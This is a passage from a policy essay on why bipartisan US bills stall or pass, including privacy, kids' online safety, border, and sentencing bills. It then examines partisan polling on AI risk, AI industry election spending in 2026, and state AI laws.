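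Who explains the decision may also matter. In June 2021, Baxter-King and colleagues found that telling people about a CDC recommendation on masks increased support for it by six points, about equally across the parties. An agency announcing test results might therefore divide people less than a president would, but only if voters in both parties still trust the agency. Fauci's endorsement had helped in October 2020 but no longer had a clear effect six months later. A party that tells its voters AI risk is exaggerated would struggle to win credit for reducing it, and might have little reason to defend its own law once the other party was enforcing it.

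## Why do some bills with support in both parties die while others pass?

Climate change and vaccination came to divide voters by party, but data privacy mostly has not. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 78 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data. Polarized voters therefore cannot be the reason Congress still has no general privacy law after years of negotiation, much of it bipartisan.

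### California and the privacy bill of 2022

By early 2022, privacy talks had been stuck for more than two years. The main negotiators were the chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate commerce committees. Cameron Kerry (2026) recounts in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* that three of the four agreed on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act: Representatives Frank Pallone (D-NJ) and Cathy McMorris Rodgers (R-WA), and Senator Roger Wicker (R-MS). Senator Maria Cantwell (D-WA), who chaired the Senate committee, did not join them.

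Their bill was a compromise. Companies and most Republicans wanted one national rule to override the growing number of state laws. Democrats and consumer groups wanted strict limits on data collection and a private right of action, which lets people sue a company that breaks the law instead of waiting for a regulator to act. Companies dislike these suits because lawyers can combine thousands of small claims into one expensive case. The bill would override many state privacy rules. In return, companies could collect only the data they reasonably needed, and people could sue over many violations. WilmerHale's *Federal Privacy Proposal Advances Through House Committee* (2022) reports that the final text delayed those lawsuits for two years, down from four in an earlier draft.

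The House committee approved the bill 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022, and the room broke into applause, according to *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Daily Dot noted that both members who voted against it were from California. One of them, the Democrat Anna Eshoo, had tried to amend the bill so that states could set stricter rules than the federal law.

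California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, and voters strengthened it in 2020 with a ballot measure that created a state agency to enforce it. After the committee vote, that agency and the group behind the ballot measure campaigned against the federal bill, and the governor and other state officials contacted Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco. She said the bill had to keep Californians protected and let states respond to new technology, and she never brought it to the floor.

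The federal bill was probably stronger than the law California was defending. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* cites a comparison of 25 features by three advocacy groups. They rated the federal bill stronger on 14, the two about equal on nine, and California's law stronger on two. The groups favored the federal bill, which may have affected their scoring. But Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, privacy scholars who would have preferred to leave room for state laws, also thought the federal bill was stronger.

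California's better argument was that its agency could update the rules as technology changed, while Congress had taken years to agree on one bill and might take many more to amend it. A legislator could reasonably prefer California's law for that reason, even if the federal bill was stronger at first.

Cantwell, the other obstacle, described the bill as too weak to pass, according to BCLP's *Recently amended pending federal privacy legislation continues to receive support and criticism*. Brookings judged that, after changes to the text, the bill differed only slightly from her own proposals. The House never voted on it, so she never had to choose between accepting it and having no bill.

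Competition for credit between the parties does not explain this failure. Democrats held both chambers and the presidency, and Pallone had led the work in the House, so they would have received most of the credit for the law. Yet a Democratic Speaker stopped it. The election campaign was not the obstacle either. Roll Call's *Advocates, industry push data privacy bill in lame-duck session* (2022) reported that both privacy advocates and industry groups were asking for a vote in that session, but Pelosi still did not schedule one.

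Credit for an existing law may have mattered. California's officials had built the country's leading privacy law and an agency to run it, and the federal bill would have replaced much of that work. The agency opposed the bill even though the bill would have let it enforce the federal law. Its leaders may have been protecting their achievement, their powers or Californians' privacy, and these motives are hard to tell apart.

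### Two more attempts at a privacy law

After Republicans won the House in 2022, McMorris Rodgers became the committee's chair. In the spring of 2024, she and Cantwell unexpectedly announced a joint bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. A subcommittee approved it in May, and the full committee scheduled a markup for June 27.

This time the main obstacle was the right to sue. Akin's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* attributes the markup's cancellation to Republican opposition to that right. Some Republicans also disliked a section that banned discrimination in the use of personal data. McMorris Rodgers dropped the section to keep their support, but many civil rights and privacy groups then withdrew theirs. The change lost her Democratic votes and didn't gain her enough Republican ones.

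Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise met with the committee's Republicans on the eve of the American Privacy Rights Act markup and left out the chair, McMorris Rodgers, according to press reports cited in IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*. The committee canceled the markup minutes before it was due to start. "This is not how the House is supposed to operate," McMorris Rodgers told reporters, as quoted in Axios' *What's next for the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). She was retiring from Congress, and nobody revived the bill after the election.

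Again, the leaders who stopped the bill belonged to the same party as the chair who wrote it. Republicans may have been reluctant to give President Biden an achievement to sign into law in an election year. But the right to sue had divided the parties since the start of the privacy debate. Leaders who only wanted to deny Biden a victory would also have had less reason to keep McMorris Rodgers out of the meeting.

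In 2022 every Republican who voted in committee supported a bill with a right to sue, and in 2024 many would not, which fits an explanation based on political credit. But the 2024 version let people sue much sooner, and Republicans had risked little by voting for the earlier bill because Pelosi's objections made it unlikely to become law. Cantwell also changed sides between the two bills. She may have wanted her name on the law, or she may have held out for stronger enforcement and got it.

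In April 2026, Republicans on the House committee introduced their own bill, the SECURE Data Act. It would broadly preempt state laws and includes no private right of action, so it drops the earlier trade between the two parties' main demands. At a June hearing, Pallone called it partisan and said it would leave many Americans with fewer protections than they have now, StateScoop reports. ITIF, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, considers the bill a great improvement on the earlier ones in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) and notes that states run by both parties have passed similar rules.

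That is true of most state laws, but it doesn't solve the problem in Congress. Democrats would give up the stricter states' rules in exchange for protections that many other states already have. Kerry thinks any comprehensive bill has little chance of passing without a trade like those of 2022 and 2024. He also notes that 20 states now have comprehensive privacy laws, so more legislators and state officials have a state law to defend than in 2022. The long delay has made it harder to agree on preemption.

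Fewer committee leaders have also backed each successive bill. Three of the four backed the 2022 bill, two wrote the 2024 bill, and the 2026 bill came from Republicans alone. A privacy law may therefore be more partisan in Congress now than when the talks began, even though voters are not far apart. Pallone, for example, accepted preemption in 2022 and attacked it in 2026, but the new bill lacks the protections he got in return in 2022. As of late 2026, the SECURE Data Act has not become law, and it will expire with the current Congress.

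### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022. Its central provision, a duty of care, would legally require social media companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression in minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024 (Legis1, 2026).

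Johnson supported the bill's purpose but said he worried about free speech, and the House never voted on it. Some conservatives feared that regulators would use the duty of care against conservative views, and some liberals feared that a Republican administration would use it against material for gay and transgender teenagers. In December 2024, after the election, the sponsors rewrote parts of the text with help from the social media company X, whose owner, Elon Musk, endorsed the result. Johnson still would not schedule a vote, which suggests that the House had reasons for not passing the bill besides denying Democrats a victory before the election.

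In 2026 House Republicans put a weaker version into a larger package, the KIDS Act. The package cleared committee in March by 28 to 24, with every Democrat opposed, after bipartisan talks broke down, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. By June, the committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, had reached a deal with Pallone that added privacy protections for minors and let states keep or pass stricter laws. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the House passed it 267 to 117 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Republicans did not have enough votes to pass it that way alone.

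The deal did not include the duty of care. Blumenthal had already called the House text "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). After the vote, he and Blackburn called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026). On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee approved Blumenthal and Blackburn's bill without a recorded objection. Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, withdrew an amendment so that the committee could pass "a clean bill" (IAPP, *US Senate committee approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*).

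Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the committee, warned the same day that the Trump administration could turn the law against LGBTQ+ young people (Sen. Edward Markey's office, *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026). A bill's supporters can lose interest in passing it as they come to distrust the people who would enforce it, much as Republicans' view of the vaccine depended on who was recommending it.

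The two competing versions come from the House and the Senate. A Republican and a Democrat lead each one, and Blackburn and Blumenthal celebrated their committee victory in a joint press release. The sponsors may care about whose text becomes law, but the versions also differ on the provision that the senators and many bereaved parents care about most. The parties have shared credit well here, but that has not been enough to pass the bill.

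### The border bill of 2024

In the fall of 2023, Biden asked Congress for money for Ukraine, Israel and the border. Senate Republicans said they would not approve the Ukraine money without stricter border policy. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, spent about four months negotiating that policy with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, and Kyrsten Sinema, an Arizona independent.

The senators published the text on February 4, 2024. The bill would have raised the standard for an initial asylum screening and paid for more Border Patrol agents and detention. It also would have required officials to turn away most people who crossed illegally once border encounters averaged 5,000 a day for a week. It left out legal status for immigrants brought to the country as children, which Democrats had usually demanded in such deals. The Border Patrol agents' union endorsed the bill.

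Donald Trump, who was about to become the Republican nominee, had opposed a deal before the text came out. The day after its release, he called it "a great gift to the Democrats" and said it would shift responsibility for the border onto Republicans. Johnson said it would be dead on arrival in the House. On February 7, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on beginning debate, which needed 60 votes. Only four Republicans, including Lankford, voted yes.

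Republicans objected to the policy, arguing that the 5,000 threshold would tolerate too many crossings and that Biden already had the power to act. Later events partly support the second argument. Biden restricted asylum by proclamation in June 2024, and crossings fell to their lowest level in decades in 2025 under Trump without a law like Lankford's. But Senate Republicans knew about the president's powers when they insisted on legislation in the fall.

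There is also unusually direct evidence of motive. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said in January that Trump was telling members of Congress not to solve the border problem because he wanted to blame Biden for it. Lankford told the Senate that a popular media commentator had threatened to destroy him if he tried to solve the border crisis in a presidential election year. Both men were criticizing their own side, so their accounts are more credible than a Democrat's would have been.

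In Gilmour's terms, this was strategic disagreement. Immigration was the Republicans' strongest issue, and a law signed by Biden would have weakened it nine months before the election. Republicans could have claimed credit for the strictest border law in decades, but Biden would have shared it. Voters already preferred Trump on immigration, so he had little to gain from more credit and a lot to lose if they came to think the problem was under control.

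Democrats then tried to benefit politically from the refusal. Chuck Schumer brought the border provisions back for a standalone vote in May 2024, which failed 43 to 50. Lankford voted against the provisions he had negotiated, calling the vote political theater. Kamala Harris promised during her campaign to sign the bill. Trump won anyway, and in 2025 Republicans used budget reconciliation to fund far more border enforcement than Lankford had obtained, without any Democratic votes. The refusal did not visibly hurt Republicans, though it's impossible to know how the election would have gone if the bill had passed.

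### Two bills that became law

The First Step Act of 2018 shortened some federal drug sentences and let many prisoners earn earlier release. A similar sentencing bill had cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2015 with votes from both parties, but Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, never gave it a floor vote. His party was split, and a vote in 2016, an election year, would have exposed the split. Passing the bill would also have given President Obama an achievement, but McConnell was still reluctant to hold a vote under Trump, which suggests that the split mattered more.

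Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, championed the new bill in the White House. Several leading Democrats opposed the version that the House passed in May 2018 because it dealt with prisons but not sentencing. Senators then added sentencing changes, and those Democrats supported it. Trump endorsed it a week after the midterm elections. McConnell allowed a vote in the lame-duck session, and the bill passed the Senate 87 to 12, with only Republicans opposed.

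Trump claimed the most visible credit for the First Step Act, and his campaign ran an advertisement about criminal justice during the 2020 Super Bowl. Democrats such as Richard Durbin and Cory Booker could also claim credit, and had worked on the subject longer. They cared a great deal about the law and had no reason to expect sentencing to decide the next election, so they accepted it even though it would help a president they wanted to defeat. Some of the credit later lost its value. In 2023 Ron DeSantis, who had voted for the House version as a congressman, called the law a "jailbreak bill" while running against Trump for the Republican nomination.

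The Take It Down Act gives websites 48 hours to remove a sexual image, real or deepfake, after a valid request. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored the bill. The Senate passed it in late 2024, but the House did not pass it before that Congress ended. In 2025 Melania Trump campaigned for it, and both chambers passed it with almost no opposition. President Trump signed it in May, and the first lady added a symbolic signature.

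Cruz, Klobuchar, the Trumps and the teenage victims who had lobbied for the Take It Down Act could all take credit for it. Some civil liberties groups warned that websites would remove lawful material to avoid penalties, but large technology companies supported the bill. It also left state laws on nonconsensual intimate images in place, so no state agency or attorney general had to give up authority.

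### What separated the laws from the bills that died

The table compares the six bills using the four signs of a fight over credit. "Partly" means the sign appears but has a plausible innocent explanation.

| Bill | Party refused terms it had accepted or demanded | Positions changed with the sponsor or president | Rival versions of a similar law | Refused because of the election calendar | Result |
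|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, 2022 | No | Partly | Yes | No | No House vote |
| Privacy, 2024 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No full committee vote |
| Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 | No | No | Yes | No | No House vote |
| Border, 2024 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Blocked in the Senate |
| First Step Act, 2018 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Law |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | No | No | No | No | Law |

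Only the border bill has strong signs of credit rivalry between the parties. It is rated "partly" on the president because Republicans funded some of the same things under Trump in 2025, but on their own terms. The First Step Act passed despite two weak signs, so a sign by itself is poor evidence that a bill will fail.

All six bills had sponsors from both parties, so that doesn't explain why some passed and others died. Agreement on the goal doesn't explain it either. The bills that died were opposed by someone who controlled the schedule and had a reason to refuse. Pelosi wanted to protect her home state. Johnson and Scalise sided with members who objected to lawsuits, and Johnson also doubted the duty of care. On the border bill, Trump held no office but could threaten the careers of the Republicans whose votes it needed. The president or his family wanted the two bills that passed, and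 their support gave reluctant Republicans a reason to schedule them or vote for them.

The bills that passed also imposed less on well-organized opponents. The First Step Act mainly affected prisoners and the Justice Department. The Take It Down Act required websites to remove material that few of them wanted to defend. The privacy bills would have overridden state laws and exposed companies across the economy to lawsuits, so they drew opposition in both parties. A federal AI law that preempts state rules could draw some of the same opposition.

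Both successes happened under Trump, when Republicans controlled Congress, and all four failures happened under Biden. That might mean Democrats are more willing than Republicans to give a rival president a legislative win. But nineteen Republican senators, including McConnell, voted for the 2021 infrastructure law, Biden's largest bipartisan achievement, although Trump urged them not to. At that time, though, Trump had just lost an election, and neither party was identified with roads as an issue. By February 2024, he was weeks from winning the nomination and was campaigning mainly on the border.

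These six bills are prominent, well-documented cases chosen for this section, not a random sample. The border bill is included because it is the clearest known example of a party refusing a deal for electoral reasons, so it doesn't show how common such refusals are. A fairer test would look for the same signs in every bill on a full list of failures, such as the 160 majority priorities in Curry and Lee's data that did not become law. Without that test, these cases can show at most that a bill can stall for years with little polarization and little rivalry between the parties, as privacy legislation did, and that a party will sometimes kill a deal it asked for when the issue is central to the next election.

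## Do voters divide by party over AI risk, and do they vote on it?

A party can gain from blocking a deal it once asked for if the issue could decide the next election, as immigration could in 2024. AI could decide an election only if voters divided by party over it and chose candidates because of it. In polls, Democrats and Republicans mostly agree on safety rules, differ moderately in how much they worry, and differ very widely when asked to choose between party leaders. Very few voters said AI drove their vote in November 2026.

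### Five things that polls measure

Polls on AI measure at least five attitudes, which can change independently: worry about AI, support for safety rules, trust in AI companies, trust in the government to regulate, and trust in one party over the other. The table compares the parties on each.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which asked about the speed of development. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, describe two Pew surveys, one of 5,023 adults about concern and one of 3,605 about trust in government. A University of Maryland group surveyed 1,202 adults about government tests for the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial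 Intelligence* (2025). Axios published the Harris Poll's ratings of OpenAI, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 citizens about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. The question on formal review comes from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, by way of the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

| What the question measured | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
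|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry: AI is developing too fast | Sept. 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Worry: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Safety rules: a government test before AI that makes important decisions goes into use | July–Aug. 2025 | 81% | 84% | −3 |
| Safety rules: a "formal review process" before release of the most advanced models (advocacy poll) | Mid-2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
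| Trust in companies: OpenAI's reputation score | May 2026 | lower | higher | −12 |
| Trust in government: the U.S. can regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 36% | 54% | −18 |
| Trust in a party: Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Feb.–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |

A minus sign means that Republicans gave the answer more often or, for OpenAI, gave the higher score. By a rough calculation from AP-NORC's margin of error, a gap between the parties of less than about seven points in a poll of that size could plausibly be due to chance.

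### Worry

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about it. By June 2025 the parties were level, because Republicans' concern had fallen by nine points while Democrats' had kept rising, from 31 percent in 2021 to 51 percent. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. Worry had grown by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so it must have grown much less among Republicans.

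By September 2026 Democrats were much more worried about AI than Republicans were. In addition to the 22-point gap on speed, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a 24-point gap on risk, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. Neither pollster repeated Pew's question, so we can't tell from these figures exactly how much the gap has grown. But in both series that do repeat a question, Democrats became more worried relative to Republicans.

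The partisan gap on global warming reached about this size between 2004 and 2008, but most Republicans then did not think warming had begun, while most Republicans now think AI is developing too fast.

Some of the Democrats' extra worry is more about jobs than catastrophe. In the Annenberg survey, 50 percent of employed Democrats and 32 percent of employed Republicans feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Fear of catastrophe is common too. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Voters in the larger group might care more about punishing criminals than about testing models.

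Public pessimism may also have leveled off. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do them more harm than good in daily life, up 11 points from April 2025. The figure was 53 percent in September.

### Support for safety rules

The parties differ much less over rules. The Maryland researchers gave people a briefing and arguments on both sides before asking their opinion. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that too much caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 79 percent wanted AI programs to pass a government test before use and 78 percent wanted government audits, compared with 81 and 77 percent in March 2024.

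These questions were about AI that makes decisions on matters such as hiring, loans and medical care, not about frontier models. The sample also came from online panels that people choose to join, which are generally less reliable than the randomly recruited panels of Pew and AP-NORC.

Large majorities also support measures closer to AI risk legislation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 adults in which 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them, and 80 percent supported federal power to block a risky system. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development. That majority must include many Republicans. If they made up 30 percent of the sample, and everyone who did not support the standards was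 a Republican, a little over half of Republicans would still have supported them.

The widest partisan gap on rules in the table, 12 points, comes from the AI Policy Institute's question, and even there, 64 percent of Republicans were in favor. The institute is an advocacy group, and such groups tend to publish results that help them, so the total may be somewhat high, but it has little reason to exaggerate the gap. The institute's *New Polling* reports that 81 percent of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred "guardrails" to no regulation. Almost any rule counts as a guardrail, so the result is weak evidence of support for any particular bill.

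For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, to choose between paired hypothetical proposals in December 2025. The proposals varied in whether they favored safety or innovation, public or private control, and national or international rules. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that favored safety than one that favored innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. Neither ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulation. However, Lundgren and Tallberg pooled all seven countries for that finding and measured ideology from left to right, not by party, so a partisan gap in the United States could still exist.

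### Trust in companies, government and parties

Republicans and Democrats have quickly diverged in how much they trust AI companies. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris poll was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by May 2026 it was 12 points higher. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. For Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the gap was only one point.

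One explanation is that people judge AI companies partly by how close they seem to Trump. If so, Republicans would have less reason to favor Anthropic than OpenAI. But Anthropic also ranked 15th of the 100 companies for overall reputation, while OpenAI ranked 68th, and a single exception is weak evidence.

Even if Republicans have a better opinion of the companies, they may not want the industry to write the rules. In Verasight's survey, 43 percent of all adults said industry-drafted regulations are mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9 percent said they are mainly meant to protect the public.

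Republicans generally dislike regulation, but in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, the share who trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively was 18 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Democrats did not object to regulators in general, since 54 percent of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with about a third of Republicans. The most likely explanation is that people were thinking of whoever ran each government. Democratic voters might therefore support testing in principle but distrust the Trump appointees who would do it, much as Senator Markey worried about who would enforce the Kids Online Safety Act.

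Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) reports that 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but this had not given Democrats a clear lead. These results are consistent with the 65-point gap in the Annenberg survey, because people who have to compare Harris with Trump mostly choose their own side, but many choose neither party when a pollster lets them.

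### How wording changes the gap

Few polls randomly vary a single word, so most evidence on wording comes from comparing different surveys. These rough comparisons suggest that the name in the question affects the answers.

The Rainey Center, a think tank, told voters that President Trump had announced a pledge requiring technology companies to build their own power plants for data centers, so that local electricity prices would not rise. Support was 65 percent among Republicans and 46 percent among Democrats. Trump's name probably lowered Democrats' support, since Semafor reports that several Democrats won elections in November 2025 after urging companies to pay more for data centers' energy. The poll had no version of the question that left him out, so the size of this effect is unknown.

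Trump's name may also raise Republican support for safety rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors regulation, polled only Republican voters. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* reports that 89 percent agreed with Trump's statement that advanced AI should have some safeguards. That is 25 points more than the share of Republicans who told the AI Policy Institute that they wanted a formal government review, but "some safeguards" is a much weaker requirement.

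Support seems to fall when a question mentions the government. In Verasight's survey, 89 percent supported independent review and 80 percent supported federal power to block a system, although part of the difference must come from blocking being the stronger measure. The parties divide much more over questions that mention other countries than over questions about safety. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans wanted AI regulation to put the public interest first, but six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate rules with other countries and six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. AP-NORC likewise found sharp party differences over competition with other countries and over the environment. A bill that requires tests would start with support in both parties, but creating an international inspector would set off a partisan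 fight from the start.

### Did AI decide votes in November 2026?

After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote. AI came last, at 1 percent, according to a webinar talk by the firm's founder, Brent Buchanan (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

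Cygnal's 1 percent measures what mattered most to people, whereas the exit polls that seem to contradict it let voters call several issues major factors. Someone who voted mainly because of prices could truthfully say that data centers also mattered. In the exit polls behind CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called data centers a major factor, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) drew the conclusion in its title from such results. But CBS News also reported that data centers were not the most crucial issue. In NBC's exit polls voters cared most about the economy, as Knox (2026) reports in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*.

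Voters who could decide on data centers directly nearly always chose to restrict them. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of the 47 local measures that Lundry (2026) counts in *Data Center Doldrums*, with 73 percent of about 260,000 votes. It averaged 76 percent when the ballot text used the words "data center" and 64 percent when it did not. Lundry, a pollster, concludes that the election was about affordability and that data centers were the visible part of the problem. Most of the complaints about data centers concern electricity bills, land and water, and would remain even if every frontier model were perfectly safe.

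It is harder to tell whether data centers helped Democrats win. Most voters who opposed having one nearby backed Democrats, and in Ohio they voted for Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat, according to CBS News (2026). But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a July poll in which 53 percent of Harris voters and 33 percent of Trump voters opposed building one within three miles of their home. In Pennsylvania in August, just over half of Republican likely voters supported building data centers, according to The Inquirer (2026).

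CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still predominantly voted for Republican candidates. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), but Democrats also did well where the subject barely came up.

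Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, promoted an exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Even if the figure is right, the advantage may not be specific to AI, because Democrats led on every issue except immigration in NBC's exit polls. It is also much larger than the two-point difference AP-NORC found on AI as a whole in September. Democrats may have gained ground during the campaign, or they may have an advantage on data centers but not on AI safety.

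### What the AI industry's money bought

AI companies and their investors cared far more about the election than most voters cared about AI. They worked mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. These groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

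Two networks dominated. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic donated to a nonprofit associated with the network on the condition that the money not be spent on elections, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans because neither wants its position tied to one party.

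The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. Bores was far from being the front-runner, and Semafor reported that the attack boosted his campaign. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In June he finished second to Micah Lasher.

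Leading the Future could count this as a win, but voters had not rejected AI regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First did not win despite spending nearly twice as much. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The race shows that a legislator who writes an AI safety law can attract millions of dollars in attacks, and other legislators will have noticed. It also shows that the safest course for that legislator's opponent in a Democratic primary is to support AI safety too.

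Both networks were less active in the general election. Sledge calculated from federal records that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending through late October went to contested general election races. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) calls a similar habit among cryptocurrency groups a "back the winners" strategy, in which small gifts to candidates who were going to win anyway reward loyalty and improve a group's record.

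The exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports one clear success for Public First, in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans and the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated him. Public First also spent $960,000 in a primary to help an Alabama Republican, who lost to a Democrat in November.

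Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, but most Republicans in close races were losing anyway. The results are therefore weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, and better evidence that the money couldn't protect a candidate from a national swing. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

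A smaller conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, used a tactic in Kansas that could do more to polarize voters. Its advertisement promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit." This encouraged Republicans to oppose AI regulation by tying it to two left-wing politicians whom many of them dislike. The group spent only $81,000 in the race, and its candidate lost, so few voters probably learned anything from the advertisement. With as much money as Leading the Future spent against Bores, the group could reach many more Republicans who have not yet heard AI rules described as a Democratic idea.

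### Why broad agreement puts little pressure on politicians

Politicians have little reason to hurry on AI rules that voters agree about but don't vote on. A senator who blocks a testing bill disappoints most voters in both parties, but hardly any of them will vote against the senator over it. The companies and donors who oppose the bill closely follow each vote and can spend millions. That imbalance helps explain why popular bills stall, and it would exist even if nobody fought over credit.

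Low voter interest in AI should weaken rivalry over credit. In the earlier example of parties A and B, B lost 6 points when A got the credit, gained 2 from its own share, and risked 10 points of damage if an incident happened. Suppose that few people vote on AI, so each of these is a tenth as large. Supporting the bill is then worth 4 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.6 to B, and blocking it is worth −0.1. A party that likes the policy would have little electoral reason to block it. But a party that dislikes the policy, or wants the floor time for something else, would lose almost nothing by letting the bill die. When few people vote on AI, a bill is therefore more likely to stall from neglect or industry opposition, and less likely to stall over credit.

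Vague agreement also lets politicians choose sides without openly defying their voters. A senator who wants companies to publish their own test results and a senator who wants the government to license models can both say they support guardrails, a position that 91 percent of Americans shared in a Quinnipiac poll. If the two oppose each other's bills, most voters will not know enough to tell which one is blocking legislation. And because 39 percent of Americans trust neither party on AI, leaders of either party could take a strong position for or against rules and expect many of their supporters to follow.

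This freedom may not last, though. Candidates' online posts about data centers went from mostly positive to strongly negative between 2024 and 2026, and Republicans' posts were even more negative than Democrats', according to a Washington Post analysis in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. Higher electricity bills and nearby construction gave people a reason to care that questions about AI's future had not. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, on which public preferences have been very sensitive to prominent events. A serious AI incident could likewise turn weak agreement into a reason to vote, and politicians would then gain much more from credit for a law and lose much more from blame for blocking one.

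## What made some state AI laws partisan and others not?

State legislatures have passed far more AI laws than Congress has, so their votes are the best evidence of what divides legislators by party on actual bills. Some bills passed unanimously and others on party lines, and the results could differ within a single state. In Colorado, Republicans voted as a bloc against one AI bill in 2021, then split over a stricter one in 2022.

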